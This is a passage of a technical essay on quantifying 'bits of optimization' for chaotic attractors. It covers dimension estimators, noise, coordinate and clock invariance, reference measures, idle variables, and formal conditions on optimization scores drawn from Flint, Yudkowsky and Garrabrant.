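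Datseris and colleagues checked the limit on an eight-variable model by Lorenz with a D_KY of 6.91. With 500 points, the estimated slope was between 5.57 and 5.94, slightly above the limit. With 10,000 points, it was between 5.51 and 7.46, a range that includes the expected value. In *Calculation of Fractal Dimension*, Sprott credits Tsonis with a stricter rule, which requires 10^(2 + 0.4D) points, or about 630 for a dimension of 2 and 63,000 for a dimension of 7. Datseris and colleagues found this rule too demanding for their example, but under both rules the required number of points grows exponentially with the dimension.

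The amount of data needed can exceed even an exponential estimate. Torcini, Politi and colleagues (1991), in *Fractal dimension of spatially extended systems*, simulated long chains of coupled chaotic maps and recorded the states of L neighbouring maps. The full attractor has far more than L dimensions, so its projection onto these L coordinates should fill the L-dimensional space. The estimated dimension reached L for L up to 5. For L = 6 it reached 5.7 at most, and for L = 9 it was still about 1.8 too low, with no sign of levelling off. Earlier researchers had taken such shortfalls as a real property of the chains.

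Edges explain some of the shortfall. A neighbourhood that extends past the edge of the attractor contains too few points, and in high dimensions a large share of neighbourhoods extend past it. Torcini and colleagues found that 27,000 points in a six-dimensional cube gave a dimension of 5.47. When they joined opposite faces so that the cube had no edges, the estimate rose to 6, with an error of around 0.1. In L dimensions, keeping the affected share below p takes about (L/p)^L points, which grows faster than exponentially with L. Edges didn't fully explain the slow convergence in the chains, and Torcini and colleagues attributed the rest to the curved, uneven way the states fill the space.

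Underestimating a target's dimension makes the target look too small. The true dimension deficit for nine neighbouring maps is zero, but underestimating their dimension by 1.8 would wrongly give them 36 bits of optimization at 20 bits of resolution.

### Noise

Noise usually raises the estimated dimension. Random errors in the readings spread the delay vectors in all m directions, so below the noise level C(ε) shrinks as ε^m, and the slope of log C(ε) against log ε is m. Above the noise level the slope is still D2. Increasing m helps tell the two ranges apart, because the slope due to noise keeps rising while the attractor's slope stays the same.

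In practice, the useful range of scales may be small. Datseris and colleagues added noise to data from the Rössler attractor, which has a dimension of about 2 in a three-dimensional space. With noise at 5% of the signal's standard deviation, most of the curve had a slope near 3. Taking that slope as the attractor's dimension would reduce the score at 20 bits of resolution from about 20 bits to zero. When they put random kicks into the equations instead, the dimension hardly changed for noise of up to 10%. Rounding the data to two decimal places made the pair-counting estimate too low but did not affect box entropies.

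### Comparing the estimators

Datseris and colleagues compared pair counting and box entropies with a newer method based on extreme value theory. For each recorded point, the newer method uses only the closest neighbours, typically the nearest 1%. If the chance of finding a neighbour within a distance r is proportional to r^D, the values of −ln r for these neighbours exceed their minimum by 1/D on average. The method inverts this average excess to get a local dimension, then takes the mean over all points.

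With clean simulated data, usually 100,000 points, pair counting was the most accurate and the newer method came close. Box entropies underestimated the dimension when the data series was short or the state space had many dimensions. For the other Rényi dimensions, including those that give more weight to rarely visited regions, Datseris and colleagues prefer entropies if there are enough data. Their plot of generalized pair counts for the Hénon map had two straight parts with different slopes, and they couldn't explain why.

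The newer method was the least affected by noise, but it also gave convincing answers for unsuitable data. It assigned a stock market index a dimension of about 2.5, and four different checks supported the result, although nothing suggests that a low-dimensional deterministic system drives stock prices. Pair counting gave visible warnings, such as curves without a single slope. Researchers had earlier used dimension estimates to wrongly claim that the whole climate has an attractor of dimension about 3. Datseris and colleagues recommend using several methods and settings, plotting the curves, and reporting the median. They consider precision beyond one decimal place unrealistic for most real data.

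The 2025 survey by Binnie and colleagues covers a much wider range of estimators, tested on smooth shapes of dimension 1 to 70. Many estimators have settings that the user must choose, and the best settings for one benchmark often did not carry over to others. The survey assumes that data lie on a smooth surface, so its results are of limited use for strange attractors, where the difference between a dimension of 1.21 and one of 1.25 matters.

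Pair counting and box counting remain standard, and the textbook by Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026), *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, covers both. We can also learn a model from the data and calculate the dimension from the model. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe neural networks that learn to reproduce a system's long-term behaviour. Since such a network supplies equations, we can compute its Lyapunov exponents and D_KY. Researchers use D_KY and other dimensions to check whether the network's attractor has the right geometry, typically after simulating at least 1,000 steps and often more than 10,000. D_KY describes the learned model, so any error in the model carries over to the estimated dimension.

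### From an error in dimension to an error in bits

The score at resolution ε is the deficit times log₂(1/ε), plus a constant. If the constant is known, an error of 0.05 in the dimension changes the score by 1 bit at 20 bits of resolution and by 5 bits at 100. The two values of D2 for the Hénon attractor differ by 0.04, which changes the score by 0.8 bits at 20 bits of resolution. The errors of 0.1 to 0.2 that Chlouverakis and Sprott report would change it by 2 to 4 bits. D2 is easier to measure than D1, but using it instead can add another error. For the baker map with p = 0.9, it would overstate the D1 score by 2.3 bits.

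The constant is usually unknown too. To estimate it for the Hénon attractor, take a square of side 4 around the attractor as the reference region. Boxes of side 1/8 to 1/128 then correspond to resolutions of 5 to 9 bits, and the straight line through the five counts gives

bits(ε) = 0.744 log₂(1/ε) − 1.21.

At 20 bits of resolution the score is 13.7 bits, compared with 14.9 if we ignore the constant.

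The constant is the height of the line at a resolution of 0 bits, where one box covers the whole reference region. The scaling isn't straight there, so we have to extend the line back from the data, and any error in the slope changes the constant. For the Hénon counts, the middle of the data is at 7 bits. If the slope is wrong by 0.05, the constant is wrong by 0.35 bits in the opposite direction, and the score at 20 bits is wrong by 0.65 bits instead of the 1 bit that the slope error alone would cause. The errors partly cancel if the slope and constant come from the same fit, but they don't if we combine a published dimension with a constant from somewhere else.

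The constant also depends on choices that leave the slope unchanged. Datseris and colleagues first rescale every coordinate to have the same spread, which changes the number of boxes at a given ε but not the dimension. The shape of the neighbourhoods also affects the constant. For a fixed point in ten dimensions, using balls of radius ε instead of cubes of half-width ε adds 8.6 bits at every resolution. If the pair count contains the slowly growing term B log(−log ε), there is no true constant, because the fitted value keeps changing as the resolution gets finer.

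Delay vectors create a further problem because the deficit depends on d, the dimension of the state space. Two delays are enough to reconstruct the Hénon attractor, but five would give the same D2. If we used the number of delays as d, the three unnecessary ones would add 60 bits to the deficit at 20 bits of resolution. The real d has to come from knowledge of the system. The volume of the basin does too, because experimenters usually discard the early part of a record, before the system has settled, and the remaining points all lie on or very near the attractor.

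## Which quantity measures the size of the target

Four possible measures of a chaotic target's size remain. Two are dimension deficits, d − D0 for the attractor as a set and d − D1 for its natural measure. The third is the full count of bits at a stated resolution, including the constant, and the fourth is the rate at which the flow contracts volume. The table gives all four for two closed loops and four versions of Lorenz's equations, with a unit cube as the basin and a resolution of 20 bits.

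| System | d − D0 | d − D1 | Count (bits) | Contraction (bits per time unit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop of length 1 | 2 | 2 | 38.3 | 2 |
| Loop of length 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 28.4 | 2 |
| Lorenz | 0.94 | 0.94 | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Lorenz, running twice as fast | 0.94 | 0.94 | 18.8 | 39.4 |
| Lorenz with weak heating (r = 0.5) | 3 | 3 | 60 | 19.7 |
| Lorenz with one dummy variable | 1.94 | 1.94 | 38.8 | 20.7 |

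Both loops attract nearby states at 1 bit per time unit in each of two directions, and the dummy variable decays to zero at the same rate. The counts for Lorenz's equations leave out the constant.

### Loops of different length

A loop of length 1,000 fits into the cube if it winds back and forth. It has dimension 1, just like the loop of length 1, so only the full box count distinguishes them. At every fine resolution, the longer loop passes through a thousand times as many boxes and therefore scores log₂ 1000 = 9.97 bits less.

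Ranking targets by deficit can even put them in the wrong order. With a tolerance of 0.005, the thickened long loop has a volume of 0.079, and a thickened torus of area 1 has a volume of 0.010. The loop is therefore the larger target by 3 bits. Ranking by deficit would make it the smaller one, because the torus has a deficit of only 1. The order by volume reverses only when the tolerance falls below about 0.0006. If noise sets the tolerance, as in the scaling law that Ott and colleagues conjectured in 1985, the noise level determines which target is smaller.

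The strands of the long loop are about 0.03 apart, so boxes wider than that are nearly all occupied. *Scale-local dimensions of strange attractors* defines a separate dimension at each resolution as the local slope of the pair-counting curve, without assuming that the slope approaches a constant. By this definition, the loop is roughly three-dimensional when the boxes are wide and one-dimensional when they are narrow.

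The full count can use either the set or the natural measure, and the two versions can differ even if D0 equals D1. Suppose the system spends 99% of its time on a stretch of length 1 on the long loop. The count that uses the set is still 10 bits lower for the long loop than for the short loop, but the count that uses the natural measure is only 0.2 bits lower, and this gap between the two versions comes entirely from the constant.

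### Changing the coordinates or the clock

An engineer can describe a circuit by its voltage or by its power, which is proportional to the voltage squared. Ideally, a target would have the same size in both descriptions.

A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse does not change dimensions. Theiler (1990), in *Estimating fractal dimension*, gives this as the reason the definition takes the limit of small sizes. Under enough magnification, a smooth change looks like a fixed stretch, which multiplies the number of boxes by a bounded factor. *(Non)Invariance of dynamical quantities for orbit equivalent flows* (2010) adds that the choice of grid doesn't affect the dimensions either.

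Lyapunov exponents don't change under a change of coordinates, for a similar reason. Let A be the matrix that describes how the flow stretches small separations over a time t. *The Lyapunov dimension and its estimation via the Leonov method* (2016) shows that a change of coordinates replaces A with BAC, where B depends only on the coordinate change at the end of the orbit and C only on the change at the start. On a bounded attractor, B and C stay bounded while A grows or shrinks exponentially, so B and C don't affect the average rate. *Invariance of Lyapunov exponents and Lyapunov dimension for regular and irregular linearizations* (2014) proves that the exponents and the Kaplan–Yorke dimension stay the same. So does the long-run contraction rate, because it is the sum of the exponents.

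Changing the clock changes the contraction rate. If Lorenz's equations run twice as fast, the orbits trace the same attractor but the rate doubles. The clock's speed can also depend on the state. *Time-metric equivalence and dimension change under time reparameterizations* (Motter and Gelfert, 2009) shows that such a clock divides all the Lyapunov exponents of an orbit by a common factor, which leaves the Kaplan–Yorke dimension unchanged. D0 and D2 don't change either.

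Changing the clock can change D1 if the measure covers several separate attractors. Suppose half the probability is on a loop and half on a torus, so D1 is 1.5. A clock that runs three times as fast on the torus gives the torus three quarters of the probability and raises D1 to 1.75, although every orbit follows the same path. Motter and Gelfert show that D1 stays the same if the measure doesn't split into separate invariant parts, as for a single attractor with one natural measure.

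Ott, Withers and Yorke (1984), in *Is the dimension of chaotic attractors invariant under coordinate changes?*, considered less smooth changes of coordinates, which are differentiable except at finitely many points. They found that these changes preserve some of the proposed dimensions but not others, and suggested reserving the word "dimension" for those that are preserved. For instance, cubing a coordinate preserves D1 but can lower D2. Gröger and Hunt explain that D1 is an average of local dimensions where those exist. Cubing can change the local dimension only at 0, and a single point with zero probability doesn't affect the average.

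According to *On the equality of Hausdorff and box counting dimensions* (Mainieri, 1990), a narrower class of coordinate changes preserves the box-counting dimension, D0, than preserves the Hausdorff dimension. To preserve D0, the change must keep distances within fixed factors of the old ones. A smooth change with a smooth inverse does this on any bounded attractor, but squaring doesn't do it near 0. Squaring turns the points 1, 1/2, 1/3, … into 1, 1/4, 1/9, … and lowers their D0 from 1/2 to 1/3. The Cantor set's D0 equals its Hausdorff dimension, and squaring leaves both unchanged, because it preserves the Hausdorff dimension, D0 can't fall below that dimension, and squaring can't raise D0 here.

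A change of coordinates that only has to be continuous can alter the dimension and even make an infinite score finite. For example, we can write each point of the Cantor set in base 3 using only the digits 0 and 2, replace every 2 with a 1, and read the result as a decimal. This continuous, reversible map turns the Cantor set into Lorenz's decimal set and lowers the dimension from 0.631 to 0.301. Another continuous change turns the Cantor set into a set with positive length, which can make an infinite score finite. Rough random maps can also raise the dimension. Falconer and Xiao (2012), in *Generalized dimensions of images of measures under Gaussian processes*, show that a map as irregular as Brownian motion doubles D2, up to the dimension of the space it maps into. To give the deficit a definite value, we therefore have to fix the coordinates at least up to smooth changes.

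Even a smooth change of variable can change the constant. Suppose the voltage can be anything from 0 to 1, and the target is between 0.09 and 0.11. If all voltages are equally likely, the target has probability 0.02 and scores 5.6 bits. If all values of the power (voltage squared) from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the target has probability 0.004 and scores 8.0 bits. Making the target ten times narrower adds 3.3 bits to both scores, so the gap stays at 2.3 bits.

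The gap comes from changing the reference measure. If we convert the uniform distribution over voltages into the matching uneven distribution over powers, the target keeps its probability of 0.02 and its 5.6 bits. *The world according to Renyi* shows that the entropy of a continuous variable changes when the variable is rescaled, but a corrected version that accounts for the volume of the outcome space stays the same under any smooth transformation with a smooth inverse.

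For a target at zero volts, the gap between the voltage and power scores grows as the target narrows, because squaring has no smooth inverse there. Voltages below 0.01 score 6.6 bits if all voltages are equally likely, but 13.3 bits if all powers are, and the second score is always twice the first. The deficit is the same in both cases, because a point has dimension 0 whether it is described by voltage or power.

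### Counting two systems together

When two systems are independent, their bits should add. The full count does this because each box in the joint state space is a pair of boxes, one from each system, so the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. Contraction rates also add, as do d − D0 and d − D1 when the limits that define the dimensions exist.

The Kaplan–Yorke formula can fail this test if we apply it to the pair as a whole. For the two independent baker maps, it lost 3.7 bits this way at 20 bits of resolution.

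The scores of systems that influence each other shouldn't simply add up. Suppose two Lorenz systems are coupled so that they always end up in the same state. The joint attractor still has dimension 2.06, but the state space now has six dimensions. At 20 bits of resolution, the joint score is 78.8 bits, while the separate scores add up to 37.5. The extra 41.2 bits are the information that one system's state gives about the other's. The full count and the deficits include this information only if we compute them from the joint state.

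### Variables that do nothing

The dummy variable in the last row of the table raises all four measures. The contraction rate rises the most if the variable resets to zero in a single step, as in the example from the comment on Flint's essay. That step reduces any volume to zero, so the rate is infinite.

The commenter suggested using Occam's razor to choose the state space. One way to apply it is to find the shortest description that predicts the quantities we care about and count only the variables in it, which excludes idle variables. This stricter rule works better than subtracting the length of the system's description from its score, because that penalty is much too small. The instruction "set 1,000 further variables to zero" takes perhaps a few hundred bits to write, while the variables add 20,000 bits to the score at 20 bits of resolution each.

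The stricter rule doesn't resolve every case. The commenter also described a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. The program's score grows with the size of the variable, but we can't discard the variable because the program uses it. The Mackey–Glass simulation has the same problem, because more samples make it more accurate but also raise its score.

The commenter hoped that two observers could always agree within some constant factor, but suspected that this was impossible. The hope was based on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits for any string. Bits of optimization have no such guarantee. If one observer uses d variables and another adds n idle ones, the second observer's score is roughly (d + n − D) / (d − D) times the first's,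 and this ratio grows without limit as n increases.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* instead suggests pairing an environment with a reference agent, possibly one that does nothing, and using the resulting distribution over states as the reference measure. If the dummy variables go to zero with or without the real agent, they have the same value under both distributions and add exactly zero bits. This method does not rely on any appeal to simplicity.

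It also requires choosing a reference agent, a distribution of starting states and a time at which to compare. Flint's definition makes the reference agent harder to choose, because it treats the engine and the object of optimization as one system, so there may be no separate agent to replace.

This comparison can also give enormous scores to trivial objects. Dovetail's example is a bottle cap, which sharply limits where water can go, although nobody would call it an optimizer. Suppose that without the cap, a litre of water would evaporate and spread evenly through a room of 100 cubic metres. The cap confines each molecule to a hundred-thousandth of that space, which contributes 16.6 bits. The litre contains about 3.3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so the cap scores more than 5 × 10²⁶ bits.

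### Does a fixed point always beat chaos?

Every target occupies at least one box, so a fixed point always gets the highest possible number of bits for a given resolution and basin. The table shows this for Lorenz's equations, where the parameter r represents the strength of the heating. When r is 0.5, the heating is too weak to keep the fluid moving, so every orbit settles at the state of rest. Turning down the heating this far raises the score by 41 bits, from 18.8 to 60, so bits don't measure achievement. The contraction rate stays the same because r doesn't appear in the divergence.

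In one sense, a lower dimension does mean more order. Theiler distinguishes a system's nominal degrees of freedom from the smaller number that remain active after it settles. Scientists often call it self-organization when physical processes reduce many variables to a few collective motions, as in smooth fluid flow or the spiral arms of a galaxy. Theiler describes estimating the dimension as one way to detect and quantify self-organization.

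But the size of an attractor can measure success only if reaching that attractor was the aim. Suppose the aim is vigorous convection, and the target is all states where the absolute value of X is at least 5. The chaotic fluid is often on target, while a fluid at rest never is, even though it has fewer active degrees of freedom and a smaller attractor.

Even then, a high score may be unimpressive, as when a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Dovetail observes that most people care about optimization because it is in some sense unusual, surprising or impressive.

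The deficits and the long-run contraction rate don't measure temporary concentration, so they can also miss optimization that doesn't last. Dovetail argues that optimization is in some sense impossible in an ergodic system, because every orbit eventually spreads out around the state space, although such systems can still appear to optimize for a while. The full count can measure temporary concentration if we apply it to the distribution of states at a chosen time.

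### If size is probability, the target is large

Four researchers who tried to connect Flint's definition with expected utility theory doubted that a target should be small at all. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To call a target small, we need a measure of size. An arbitrary state space doesn't come with one.
2. The most natural measure is probability, which says how likely the system is to end up in each region.
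3. An optimizing system reliably reaches its target.
4. The target is therefore likely, and by this measure it is large.

The conclusion conflicts with *The ground of optimization*, which requires the target to be small and the system to move towards it predictably. The natural measure is an extreme case because it gives the whole attractor probability 1, and so 0 bits of optimization.

One reader replied that the two requirements refer to different distributions. The target is unlikely if there is no agent or the agent acts at random, but likely when the real agent is present. Another reader suggested using entropy instead, since a stronger optimizer leaves less to learn from seeing the final state.

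The four researchers accepted that the first reply works when we are uncertain whether an optimizer is present, because we can then ask how likely the target would be without one. But if we already know the optimizer is there, it may be unclear what the world would be like without it. They also pointed out that this approach doesn't explain what makes something an optimizing system, because the reference distribution describes a world without the optimizer.

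For attractors, comparing before and after avoids most of this difficulty. In the baker map with gaps, if the starting states are uniform over the square, the strips that the system will occupy after 20 steps have an initial probability of (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.0003. After 20 steps they have probability 1. This increase gives 11.7 bits, and we don't have to imagine a world in which the map doesn't exist. We still have to choose the distribution of starting states.

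The researchers answered the suggestion about entropy by saying that entropies of continuous variables depend on how we describe the space. Differential entropy depends on the coordinates, and relative entropy on the choice of an underlying measure. The voltage example supports their answer, because the same target is worth either 5.6 or 8.0 bits.

Their objection affects the constant much more than the slope. If the densities of two reference measures are always within a factor of four of each other, the probabilities they give each box also differ by at most a factor of four, so the scores differ by at most 2 bits at any resolution. Both measures therefore give the same deficit. A reference measure changes the slope only if its density goes to zero or infinity near the target, as it did at zero volts, or if it was chosen from the start to give the attractor special weight.

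The four researchers don't consider this dependence a defect. They think probabilities and possibilities belong to somebody's model of the world, so the state space does too, and nobody would have a reason to include dummy variables in it. This is a reasonable way to choose d, but it makes the size of a target depend on who describes it.

They also suggested assigning probabilities to whole trajectories and asking how likely the system is to pass through a region during some interval. For a chaotic attractor, this probability depends heavily on the interval's length. A typical Lorenz orbit eventually visits every box with positive natural measure, so the probability of hitting any such box approaches 1 as the interval grows.

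### Conditions on any measure of optimization

A reference measure quantifies how unlikely a target was, but not how much anyone wanted it. According to *Order-theoretic optimization*, an ordering of states is enough to tell whether a trajectory is improving. Comparing how strongly two trajectories optimize typically requires more structure, such as a probability measure or a utility function.

The essay that presented Scott Garrabrant's proposal used both. It considered scores that depend on a default distribution, the distribution that an action produces and a utility function, and it listed six formal conditions:

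1. The score varies continuously with all three.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number doesn't change it.
3. Adding the same number to all utilities doesn't change it.
4. If expected utility stays the same, the score is zero.
5. Higher expected utility always gives a higher score.
6. If an action leads to one of two distributions by chance, its score is the corresponding average of their scores.

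Yudkowsky's measure fails the first, fourth and fifth. For example, if three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees the middle outcome scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits. An action that gives the worst or the best outcome with equal probability scores 0.79 bits on average, although its expected utility is 2, compared with 3 for the first action.

The essay also included a seventh, informal property, that the measure should be interesting and not weird, so it shouldn't merely repeat expected utility. It then proved that a score meets the six formal conditions only if it is the expected value of the original utility function, shifted so that the default scores zero and multiplied by some positive factor. The essay presented this as moderately strong evidence that no measure can have all seven properties, although the factor may depend on the default distribution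 and the utility function in complicated ways.

The result says little against counting the bits of an attractor. An attractor has no utility function, so we have to supply one, such as 1 for boxes that contain part of the attractor and 0 for all others. Let t be the default probability of the target and s the probability that the system reaches it. The six conditions then require a score of

c (s − t),

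where c may depend on t. If we choose c = log₂(1/t) / (1 − t), certain success scores exactly log₂(1/t), the usual count. The theorem assumes finitely many outcomes, so this works at any fixed resolution but not in the limit of zero box size.

The same conditions do exclude the count that uses D1. Baker maps with p = 0.5 and p = 0.9 reach the same boxes with certainty, so they have the same expected utility and must get the same score. But the D1 count gives 11.7 bits for p = 0.5 and 22.3 bits for p = 0.9.

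Garrabrant's proposal gives up the sixth condition, but the essay shows that it satisfies the other five. For an improvement, the proposal counts only the smallest disturbance that would have been enough to produce it. For a decline, it subtracts the smallest disturbance that would restore the default's expected utility.

The order of the two distributions in the relative entropy matters for a yes-or-no target, and the essay puts the default distribution first. If the default probability of success is 1/4, a system that succeeds 99% of the time scores 4.2 bits, one that succeeds 99.9% of the time scores 6.7, and one that always succeeds scores infinitely many. Any attractor that a system reaches with certainty would therefore score infinitely many bits at every resolution where it leaves some boxes empty.

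Reversing the order gives 2 bits for certain success in this example, and log₂(1/t) in general. The smallest disturbance that guarantees success moves all the probability into the target and spreads it over the target's boxes in proportion to their default probabilities. For the baker map with p = 0.9, the reversed score is therefore the box count of 11.7 bits. It omits the other 10.6 bits of the D1 count, because reaching the attractor doesn't require visiting some boxes more than others.
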